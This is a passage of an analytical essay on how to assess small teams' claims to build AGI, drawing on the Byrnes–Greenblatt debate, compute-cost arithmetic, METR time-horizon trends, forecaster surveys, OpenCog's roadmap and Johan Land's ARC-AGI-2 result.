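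Losing two of its six researchers must hurt Keen, but both men left to pursue a version of cheap, continual learning, so their departure isn't evidence against the idea. Carmack called his own search a decade-long task, and the date he gave, 2030, has not yet arrived.

### Byrnes and the simple core

In June 2025, Steven Byrnes, who studies the dangers of brain-like AI, predicted a much more dramatic change. He expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to *superintelligence*, which works things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks this could take as little as a single training run or as long as two years. Unlike Carmack, he dreads the prospect and hopes the people working on it keep failing.

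Byrnes believes that language models will never reach AGI, however much their makers improve them, so somebody will eventually have to find another method. The human brain shows that one exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which begins with no knowledge of the world. People later invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain they had used on the African savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

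He guesses that a machine with this core could be trained and run at human level on something like one gaming graphics card. Once it did anything impressive, he expects it would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to become superintelligent. Language models become useful quickly by imitating what people have written, but he thinks this keeps them close to the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look useless for a long time. If it could reach human understanding unaided, he sees no reason for it to stop there. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became much better than the best human players.

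Why has nobody found such a valuable algorithm already? Byrnes concedes that discoveries of this kind are rare when there is a fortune to be made, but they do happen. Somebody could have put wheels on suitcases decades earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, may yet turn out to have a short proof, even though it has carried a $1 million prize for years.

The figure of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the work after the first impressive results, and Byrnes expects most of the work to come before them. A team without such results can't use the figure to argue that it is nearly finished. The upper end of the range also favours large laboratories. Six people would need five years to do 30 person-years of work. A laboratory that learned of the method and assigned 300 researchers to it could in principle finish in about five weeks, though research seldom divides so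 neatly. The small team stays ahead only if very little work remains or if it can keep its method secret.

### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that he thinks even a method completely different from language models would probably arrive gradually and be developed by someone with a lot of computing power. He doesn't assume that language models will scale to superintelligence.

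New technologies usually work badly before they work well. An early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much computing as a brain to match a human expert, so only the owner of a very large cluster could use it at that stage. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody to train a related system on a far bigger machine, and use it to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This could happen even if the system's core were simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but those models still took years to develop.

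This reply holds only if the owner of the large cluster also has the method. That is a reasonable assumption, because AI researchers have generally published their ideas or taken them to new employers, but an unusually discreet small team could keep a good idea secret.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones. An inefficient brain-like learner attached to a language model might be useful years before it was impressive by itself, so progress would look like a continuation of the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that the two would work well together. He compares the language model to a device in a clever person's head that makes her repeat remarks she doesn't understand, which would only get in her way when she wanted to ask what they meant. Greenblatt replies that imitation in language models involves more than repetition, since training on miscellaneous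 code makes them better at many other kinds of tasks.

They also disagree about AlphaZero. Greenblatt estimates that a system of that kind needs 30 to 300 times more computing to go from the level of a skilled player to one far above any human. Before AlphaZero, machines also took many years to pass through the human range at chess and Go. A small team may not be able to afford even a 30-fold increase in computing.

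Another participant pointed out that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of parts that help individually. Somebody else answered that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, you may have nothing that runs until you add the last piece. The order in which people rediscover the parts therefore matters, and so does what a partial success looks like. Mice have simpler brains that work well, but a machine with a mouse's intelligence might earn nothing and attract no attention, which would fit Byrnes's story.

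A more concrete objection is that Carmack's gaming card may have too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each takes one byte to store, they need 100 terabytes, over 6,000 times the memory of the 16-gigabyte card that Keen used for its robot. Carmack would say that such comparisons are far too pessimistic, because brains are sloppy, slow and busy with a lot of things that don't matter. He may be right, but nobody knows how much of the brain a designer could leave out.

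Byrnes has good evidence that an efficient learner can exist, but much weaker evidence that it would arrive suddenly. An adult human brain is a finished product, so we can learn little from it about what unfinished versions of a machine could do. Greenblatt's expectations come mostly from how AI and other technologies have developed so far. Someone who expects the next method to be unlike all of them can discount that record, but has no other record to use instead.

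### What Greenblatt's 3% covers

Greenblatt put a probability of about 3% on a small team's sudden success. A sceptic may be tempted to quote this as the chance that a small team builds AGI, but the event he described is much more specific:

- the team has less computing power than 32 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI developers use, or the equivalent;
- its system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks;
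- it does so before any larger and better-resourced group has created powerful AI;
- other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for example because of regulation.

A small team wouldn't count if it took six months to make the same progress, or if it built a machine equal to a typical adult and stopped there. If Keen spent its entire $20 million in one year renting H100s at $2 an hour each, it could rent about 1,140 of them, some 36 times the limit, so it could succeed completely without Greenblatt's event happening. Greenblatt added that 3% was only what his own reasoning suggested, and that in a real forecast he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagreed.

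Another of his estimates is more useful for judging small teams. He estimated about a 10% chance that a sudden leap in methods, worth at least two years of overall AI progress, would happen before AI can fully automate AI research. A group of any size could make that leap.

### The computing gap in numbers

How far does $20 million go? At $2 an hour it rents an H100 for 10 million hours. The chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The total is:

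10,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

As of September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 35 times as many.

Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. If they cut it to a third each year, the small team could match that run after about 3.2 years, when the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of about 35. If they cut it to a sixth each year, the wait is about two years. The table shows how the wait changes with the assumptions. In every row except the fourth, the team is assumed to spend all its money on one run, leaving nothing for salaries or failed experiments.

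| Assumption | Gap | Years at threefold gains | Years at sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | 35 times | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| $1 an hour | 17 times | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| $4 an hour | 69 times | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| $2 an hour, a quarter of the money for the run | 139 times | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| $2 an hour, all the money, rival's run ten times larger | 347 times | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Rental prices go up and down, but doubling them adds less than eight months to the wait, even at the slower rate. The team's other spending and its rivals' spending since September 2025 can matter more.

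The years in the table show how far the team is behind. It won't necessarily catch up in that time, because its rivals can use the same published improvements. A rival that keeps spending 35 times as much will still be 3.2 years ahead in 2030. To catch up, the team needs a 35-fold improvement that nobody else has. Greenblatt equated his two-year leap with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective computing power, which would be more than enough if taken literally, although he doubted that the conversion meant much.

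### What the gap means for each route

A small team that trains a model from scratch by known methods has much less computing than its larger rivals, so it has little chance of reaching AGI first. It would succeed only if its rivals stopped, or if they all missed something that the published methods could already do. It may still build an excellent specialised product, because that needs much less computing.

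A small team can close most of the gap by building on an existing model, because somebody else has paid for the training and the team can spend its money on what it adds. If the team downloads a model, it inherits the *open-model lag*, the time by which the best freely available models trail the best private ones. With a lag of six months, the team's disadvantage would fall from 3.2 years to half a year. With a lag of one year, it would still fall by about two-thirds. The lag can look shorter than it is if the open models' training data included questions from the tests used to compare them.

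A team that rents the leading commercial model avoids this lag, but it still starts behind a maker that has a better unreleased model. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from such a model.

Building a harness, or software around an existing model, is probably the most likely way for a small team to be first in the literal sense. Suppose the agreed pass mark for AGI is 80 and the best available model scores 78. A harness might add three points, letting the team pass a few weeks before the model's maker releases a better version. Individuals can already get striking results this way, as the developer Johan Land did on a puzzle benchmark using commercial models. But the team would have contributed only 3 of the 81 points. It could fairly claim to have assembled the first system to pass, but not to have worked out how to build general intelligence. The maker could probably reproduce the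 harness quickly.

For a team with a new method, the 35-fold gap may hardly matter. A participant in the 2025 exchange estimated very roughly that a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. At the prices above, $20 million buys 48 lifetimes of that computing. If Carmack, Sutton and Byrnes are right that a machine can learn about as efficiently as a person, Keen can already afford several dozen attempts to train one, and what it lacks is ideas. If early versions need 1,000 times as much computing, as in Greenblatt's example, $20 million buys about a twentieth of an attempt.

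These views can be turned into rough odds. Greenblatt gives a 10% chance of a sudden leap. If we assume, purely for illustration, a one-in-four chance that a small team would be the one to make that leap, and an even chance that it would then reach AGI before a larger rival copied the method, the chance that any small team gets there first is 1.25%. With 50 such teams, the average team's chance is 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. Somebody closer to Byrnes might start from 60%, which gives 7.5% for all the teams together and 0.15% for the average one.

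The inputs are guesses, and a team with Carmack's record can reasonably claim a better chance than the average. Still, his "couple percent" for himself is higher than the total for all small teams in the first calculation, so it makes sense only to someone who already thinks a leap is fairly likely. Even someone confident that some small team will win has little reason to believe a particular team that says it will, unless that team can show what distinguishes it from the other 49.

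### What would shift the odds

Greenblatt points out that we would expect huge investment along the way if the path to AGI were gradual, but would have no particular reason to expect it if the path were sudden. Huge investment has happened, and he counts this as about two to one in favour of the gradual path. That would lower a 10% estimate of the chance of a sudden path to about 5%, but a 90% estimate only to 82%, so people who started with very different estimates would still disagree widely.

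A system trained from scratch on a handful of chips would be stronger evidence for small teams if it did something the leading models can't. The task would have to reward learning, since a simple specialised program can beat a language model at plenty of things. Keen's slides describe a suitable test. A single agent would learn eight Atari games in sequence, without being told which game it was playing. It would go through the sequence three times, playing each game for about two hours per round, and only the last round would count. If it remembered the early games and learned the later ones faster because of them, Keen would have made progress on two of the problems its slides list as open. Other researchers would then need to repeat the result and test whether the same program could learn something other than a video game.

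Greenblatt's view would gain support if brain-like methods first appeared as modest improvements to language models, if they worked at first only on very large clusters, or if efficiency improved steadily without a leap. Byrnes thinks language models will never be able, for example, to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, that would remove his reason for expecting a different method, and with it much of the small teams' opportunity.

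A small team's lack of results is harder to interpret. According to Byrnes, the winning project would look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeded, so having no results doesn't count heavily against a team. But projects that will fail also look unimpressive, and there are many more of them. A founder can correctly say that her lack of results is consistent with a coming breakthrough, but that gives nobody a reason to expect one from her.

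## Comparing a claim with roadmaps and past predictions

If a founder has a plan but no results yet, an examiner can compare the plan with a *roadmap*, an ordered set of milestones towards a goal, and with how earlier predictions turned out. These comparisons can give the examiner a fair idea of how much work is left, how fast the team would have to do it, and what outsiders should see along the way, but they cannot prove the founder wrong.

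### Kinds of roadmap

In 2009, researchers including Goertzel and Bach met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to agree on milestones for AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) arranges these *capability milestones* by how children develop. One axis follows Jean Piaget's stages of thinking, from the infant who learns to grasp things to the adolescent who can reason about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn from other people and their culture. The tasks include learning an arbitrary video game, taking part in a preschool, working through the school reading books and joining a high-school class. In another task, taken from Steve Wozniak of Apple, a robot knocks on the door of an unfamiliar house, explains itself, finds the kitchen and makes coffee the way the householder likes it. The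 most advanced milestone is Nilsson's employment test.

The map gives no dates and doesn't prescribe a method or route. A team could also cheat with what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a program that sends each task to a separate specialised program. To prevent this, they want examiners to draw a few dozen related tasks from a broad class, such as tasks set in any preschool rather than one the developer has already seen. They also concede that a system could pass the preschool milestone with a design that can't be extended to meet the remaining requirements.

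Machines haven't developed abilities in the same order as children either, as GPT-5's uneven profile shows. The map is still useful as a checklist, but an examiner shouldn't assume that a system near the top has passed everything below.

A *research programme* lists problems to solve. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps for the next five to ten years, so it would end between 2027 and 2032. Amii's *Learning from experience* describes the plan as partial documentation of Sutton's work with Carmack, so the plan is the closest Keen has to a published roadmap.

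The early steps are modest. In the first, a program predicts a number from a list of inputs while the relation between them slowly changes. After each example it adjusts the weight it gives to each input:

change in weight = step size × error × input

If the error is 3 and two inputs both equal 1, a step size of 0.1 for the first input moves its weight by 0.3, while a step size of 0.001 for the second moves its weight by 0.003. Normally an expert picks a single step size for all the inputs. Sutton and colleagues want the program to learn one for each input, so that it adapts quickly where an input matters and ignores the rest. Later steps in the roadmap add the ability to invent new inputs, act and plan, and the last three are prototypes of whole systems. One of these prototypes is called Oak, a name Sutton later gave his laboratory.

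Sutton and colleagues call all research plans "suspect and provisional" and expect people to take their plan's steps out of order. An examiner can ask a team following the plan which steps it has finished, but would struggle to work this out from a product alone. Finishing a prototype would not amount to achieving AGI.

Large laboratories also publish dated goals. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks still needed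 human intervention.

OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher helps put a small team's promise in proportion, even though a goal is not a forecast. A founder who promises AGI by the end of 2027 is promising something broader than an automated researcher, three months before OpenAI's target date and with a tiny fraction of the money. She might have a good reason to think she can do it, and an examiner would want to hear it.

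*Measured trends*, finally, record how fast systems have improved and let people extend the line.

### The time horizon

The trend forecasters quote most is the growth in models' *time horizons*, measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't how long the model takes or how long it can run without stopping.

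METR assembles tasks, largely in software and related technical work, and times skilled people on them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way of writing the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so a model with a one-hour horizon can't be relied on to do an hour's work. For a model with a 60-minute horizon and k = 1, the chance is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one.

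In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which sets the trend back by less than six weeks if the horizon doubles every four months. Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

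In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month of work (about 167 hours) and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) if it was in fact 16 hours that month and kept doubling.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
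|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | Late 2029 |

All six dates are extrapolated from a starting point that METR can't estimate accurately. They also refer to a 50% success rate on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. A system could have a one-year time horizon on such tasks and still be unable to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

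In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) suggest testing trends like this by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. If investors had put a tenth as much into AI since 2019, horizons would probably have grown more slowly, so anyone who extends the trend is assuming that large spending will continue. A small team with a new method can't rely on that trend and has to show one of its own.

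### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, largely because they predict different milestones. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone involves tests of language, school mathematics and a video game. The stronger one also requires the system to assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project starts with a narrower milestone, a system that can take over all the programming at an AI company.

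The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much more demanding definition. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of forecasting in other fields.

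Those dates are easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050. Using the experts' 75% point of 2065 as well, the overall chance reaches one half around 2057. (Combining medians like this is rough, since different experts stand behind each number.)

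Even among people answering the same survey, wording can move the date by more than half a century. The dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues carried out in October 2023. The researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would reach the first target by 2027. The gap between the two dates is odd, because an occupation is itself a complicated task, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the results of three surveys:

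| Survey | Better at every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, one date moved 13 years closer and the other 48. Researchers with firm, well-founded views wouldn't have changed their estimates so much in a year. A founder who promises AGI by 2028 can honestly say that her date roughly matches the Metaculus forecast, and a critic can honestly say that it is 22 years earlier than the experts' date, because the two forecasts are about different machines.

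A critic also shouldn't rely too heavily on the experts' caution. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% success by 2030. Suppose, cautiously, that the best system at the start of 2026 could complete only half-hour tasks at that success rate. The task length would have to double four times to reach eight hours. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the rate the UK's AI Security Institute measured for 80% success, AI would reach eight hours in mid-2027.

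People who forecast AI seem to have made two opposite mistakes, expecting AGI too early and high benchmark scores too late. Both could happen if benchmarks capture less of general intelligence than their designers hoped. An examiner should give experts' scepticism somewhat less weight when a founder promises a high benchmark score, but should look to the record of premature AGI predictions when she promises AGI under a strict definition.

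### The comparison, step by step

Suppose the founder of a six-person company says that within twelve months her system will handle any office project that takes a professional a month. The system now completes half of the tasks that take a person 30 minutes. An examiner could compare her claim with METR's trend.

1. Translate the claim into the roadmap's milestones. "Any office project that takes a month" becomes a horizon of 167 hours, on a wider range of tasks than METR uses. Armstrong and colleagues warn against making a claim weaker or stronger at this stage to suit one's own side.
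2. Mark the milestones that the team has already shown to outsiders. Here that is a horizon of 30 minutes.
3. Find the unsolved parts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, distinguish *grind*, which takes hard work and money, from *insight*, which takes an idea nobody has had. Managers can often estimate grind quite well, at least on projects they aren't working on themselves. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the founder's system forgets everything overnight, and nobody knows how to fix that, she can't date the solution as though it were a matter of typing.
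4. Compute the implied speed-up. Going from 30 minutes to 167 hours takes 8.4 doublings. Fitting them into twelve months means one every six weeks or so, nearly three times as fast as the leading developers' four months.
5. Ask what should be visible within six months. Half of the doublings would bring the horizon to about nine hours. If it has reached only two hours by then, the team has made two of the four doublings it needed and is well behind its own schedule.

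A founder may object to the fifth step because she expects slow progress followed by a leap. That objection is legitimate if she raises it at the start and names something else that people will be able to see in six months.

The arithmetic depends on having a scale. With the capability map or the Alberta Plan, the examiner can count milestones, but she can't say that one milestone is twice as far along as another, so she has to judge the speed-up rather than calculate it.

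### OpenCog's ten years

Goertzel's project OpenCog shows how to make this comparison with a real claim, and how a claim can avoid being proved wrong. OpenCog is open-source software that tries to reach AGI by combining several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours. Reporting on a later talk, The New Atlantis (2009) noted that he had seven years left and that his ten-year prediction had carried the caveat "if we really tried". An estimate from the same year put OpenCog's chance of success within ten years at 80%, given $3 million a year. The project's 2011 roadmap gave 2019–2021 for "Full-On Human Level AGI".

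An examiner in 2011 could fairly have used the capability map to assess this claim, because Goertzel had helped to draw it. The claim corresponds to the far end of the map, a machine able to do the jobs people do. The work shown in Goertzel's 2009 talk included a dog in the virtual world Second Life, playing with two characters controlled by programmers, which was some way short of preschool ability. The speed-up the claim required can't be calculated properly, but AI researchers had worked for more than fifty years without building a machine that could get through preschool, and the claim was that a team with $3 million a year would cover the whole map in about ten.

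People disagreed about the unsolved parts. In online arguments about the roadmap, a critic said that being able to develop AGI within a decade was a very extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. A member of the project replied that published papers and talks explained why the design would work once fully built. He added that building it needed no major new idea, so it was unlikely to take more than about 20 years with adequate funding. Another participant, using his own graph of when AI might arrive, gave the roadmap's date about a 12% chance.

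The papers were reasonable evidence that OpenCog was a serious design. They were much weaker evidence for the predicted date, because nobody had shown that the parts would work together, and a project that depends on an untested interaction may still need an insight. Goertzel acknowledged that he had neither a mathematical proof that the design would work nor a rigorous calculation behind his estimate, which he once gave as three to ten years. He would have considered the work about equally worthwhile if it took five times as long, or fifteen to fifty years.

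The roadmap's dates passed without human-level AGI. In 2020 Goertzel explained that the money had never come.

Nobody can score an estimate such as "an 80% chance if the project gets $3 million a year" if the project doesn't get that money. Armstrong and Sotala treat every plan as a conditional prediction that it will succeed if somebody carries it out. Such a prediction can be sincere, but few small teams get all the money they ask for, so most will never find out whether they were right.

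The condition was also vague. Goertzel said elsewhere that $10 million a year for a decade, or $100 million in total, would be ample, but that with care and some luck, $1.5 million a year might bring amazing results in as little as three years. He thought volunteers might even manage without funding, although that path would be particularly difficult. Whether the condition failed therefore depends on which of these funding levels one uses.

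An examiner could have asked how likely the funding was. If the chance of funding was one in seven, an 80% chance of success with it would mean about an 11% chance overall, ignoring the possibility of success without it. That is almost exactly the figure the sceptic with the graph gave, so the two forecasters might have disagreed more about fund-raising than about AI.

She could also have asked for milestones with their own small budgets, such as "With $500,000 and eighteen months, our virtual child will pass half of a standard set of preschool tests, in a room we haven't seen." OpenCog did have several people working on a two-year project in Hong Kong, so somebody could have scored a milestone like this even though the full budget never arrived. Suppose a design that works would reach each milestone 70% of the time, and one that doesn't would reach it 20% of the time. Each miss then multiplies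 the odds that the design works by 0.3/0.8. Somebody who was 80% confident that the design works should drop to 60% after one miss, 36% after two and 17% after three. A single success would instead raise their confidence from 80% to 93%.

Goertzel's later dates are easier to check. In March 2024 he said it was quite plausible that humanity would reach human-level AGI in three to eight years, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* (2024). He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. He cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations, the rapid improvement of language models and his own new system, OpenCog Hyperon, and added that he could be wrong. His forecast covers AGI built by anyone and specifies no budget. It will have failed if there is no human-level AGI by the end of 2032.

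### Ninety-five earlier predictions

Goertzel's record is one case, but Armstrong and Sotala looked for a pattern in a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range. Most commonly, predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, with 34 of the 95 in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put it about as far into the future as the others did.

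A popular explanation is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Another explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to hold the predictor to it.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", meaning roughly an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on experts. Treating this column as a measure of expertise put several people, including Kurzweil and the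 roboticist Rodney Brooks, in both groups and made Goertzel a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction, blamed a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published the spreadsheet.

Armstrong then compared people working specifically on AGI with other AI researchers. In the AGI group, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% in the other group. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for predictions made since 2000 of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. So this kind of expertise does go with different predictions, though not necessarily better ones.

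Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three explanations. Researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people usually do; they may know something that others don't; or the people who choose to work on AGI may already be optimists. The third explanation doesn't require any bias. If 100 researchers' guesses average 2050, and the ten with the earliest guesses start companies, the founders' average will be before 2050 even if the group's average is correct. Grace found that the data fit all three explanations about equally well. She thinks this selection effect almost certainly accounts for some of the difference.

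Every AGI prediction that has come due has failed. This record is a good reason to start with a low probability for a team's claim, but an examiner can't use it to determine whether that team is the exception. Until AGI first arrives, every prediction that comes due must fail, including those by people who understood the problem well. A similar tally for powered flight would have recorded only failures up to 1903.

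The predictions in the database generally concern when AI will arrive anywhere, whereas most small teams claim that they will build it themselves, which is less likely. A founder who promises AGI in two years, rather than a comfortable twenty, deserves credit for choosing a date when she can still be held to her prediction, but that doesn't make the date more probable.

The record does undermine trust in confidence and reputation. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of AI expected rapid progress, and the criticism by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who said the field was on the wrong track. By any reasonable standard of the time, the founders should have been more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be right. An examiner who relied on credentials would have been wrong, so a famous programmer or a prize-winning scientist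 on a small team should change her estimate less than a milestone the team has reached.

### A method with late milestones

A founder might reply that roadmaps describe other people's methods, and that hers will have little to show until it is nearly finished. Byrnes expects the winning project to follow this pattern. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) give a possible reason for it in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*

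They imagine an AGI with ten essential components. With all ten it matches a person, with eight it is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. They call this dependence *cognitive synergy*, and they call it "tricky" because they also assume that, for any particular task, somebody can build a simple specialised program that beats the six-component system. If so, specialised programs will do better than the unfinished AGI on every test of partial progress. They conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about intermediate results, since a partial AGI, like two-thirds of a brain, may not be much use. They offer this as a hypothesis and say they would celebrate if somebody found a good test. The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with the OpenCog roadmap of the same year, which set dated milestones.

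The objection that a team uses a different method is strong against a research programme, because such a team has no reason to complete Sutton's twelve steps. It is fairly strong against a trend measured on language models. It doesn't excuse a finished system that fails the tasks on the capability map, because those tasks don't assume a method, but an unfinished system might fail them all.

Even then, the examiner can compare the unfinished system with its own earlier versions instead of with specialised programs. If the components strengthen one another, later ones should add more than earlier ones did. Suppose the system scores 5 with four components, 7 with five, 11 with six and 19 with seven. Each addition is worth twice the previous one, as we should expect from synergy. If each component adds only two points, that counts against the founder's theory. This test is possible years before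 the system can do anything impressive.

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made another suggestion in reply to Goertzel and Wigmore. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if the same system had a history of learning skills up to that point. Goertzel answered that somebody could program in the final ability and reveal it a little at a time. A developer who chooses the skills could do this, but it is much harder if an outsider picks the next skill and watches the system learn it within a week.

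The objection is also more convincing for distant goals than for near ones. A team that expects to need another ten years can reasonably have three components out of ten and nothing to demonstrate. A team that promises AGI in eighteen months should already have most of its components, and by Goertzel and Wigmore's own account, a system with eight of the ten is badly impaired but does something. If that team can show neither the components nor the impaired system, cognitive synergy doesn't explain why.

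## What evidence a claim should provide

If a team says that its system is already AGI, or most of the way there, an examiner can ask to test it. Eight requirements guard against most of the ways a good result could mislead the examiner. They apply to large laboratories too, but meeting some of them takes a much bigger share of a small team's budget.

| Requirement | Error it guards against | Cost to a small team |
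|---|---|---|
| Definition and threshold fixed beforehand | Choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores | A few days of writing |
| Held-out tests run by outsiders | Contamination, and tuning the system to the test | An examiner's fee and one full run |
| One unchanged system throughout | Adding up the abilities of several systems, or repairing one between tests | Almost no money, but no bug fixes until the end |
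| Breadth beyond the team's chosen tasks | Mistaking a specialist for a generalist | New tasks in every domain, and a high risk of failing |
| Resource budget and human help disclosed | Crediting the system with work that people or other companies' models did | Careful records |
| Ablations against a simple baseline | Crediting the wrong part of the system | One full run for each part removed |
| Repeated runs, with failures reported | Publishing a lucky run | Several times the cost of one run |
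| Independent replication | Mistakes or deceit in the team's own set-up | Giving somebody else the system or the method |

A *simple baseline* is the plainest system that might do the same job, such as a rented model without the team's software.

Writing down a definition, freezing the system and recording human help are cheap, so a small budget doesn't excuse a team for skipping them. Ablations and repeated runs are more expensive because each one means paying for the whole test again. Replication may require a team to reveal a secret that could be worth more than everything else it owns.

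Four results from small projects show the kinds of problems these requirements can reveal. None of the builders claimed to have AGI, but each reported a score that looked remarkable for the size of the project, and outsiders could check at least part of each result.

### How much of Land's score was his own

In February 2026 Johan Land, an independent researcher, took first place on the verified leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of coloured-grid puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports a score of 72.9%, against 54.2% for the next best system.

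His program sends each puzzle to existing models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, up to 29 times in all. Some requests give the puzzle as text, some as a slightly distorted picture, and some ask for a computer program that solves it. If the early answers agree, his program stops. Otherwise three more copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the reasoning side by side and pick two answers. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the two guesses that the benchmark allows.

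The score itself is good evidence, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran the test on puzzles that Land had never seen. He had tuned his program on the public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. The system changed between the two runs because a privacy setting on the hidden test stopped the models from running and debugging their code. Land had to substitute a version that wrote each program in one go, which he disclosed and which probably lowered his score. He reports only one run of each test. With 120 puzzles, the luck of the selection gives a margin of roughly eight points either way, so his lead of nearly 19 points looks real even if the exact score is uncertain.

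It is harder to divide the credit between Land's program and the models it used. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9%, at $1.90 a puzzle. Land's program added 20 points, but it cost $38.99 a puzzle and also used two other companies' models. His detailed analysis of his run on the public puzzles partly explains the gain. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, and his program solved 128 of the 167 grids. Taking the most common answers from the same 29 attempts would have solved 120. The judging step, his most original idea, therefore added about five percentage points. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from asking the rented models many times and in different ways.

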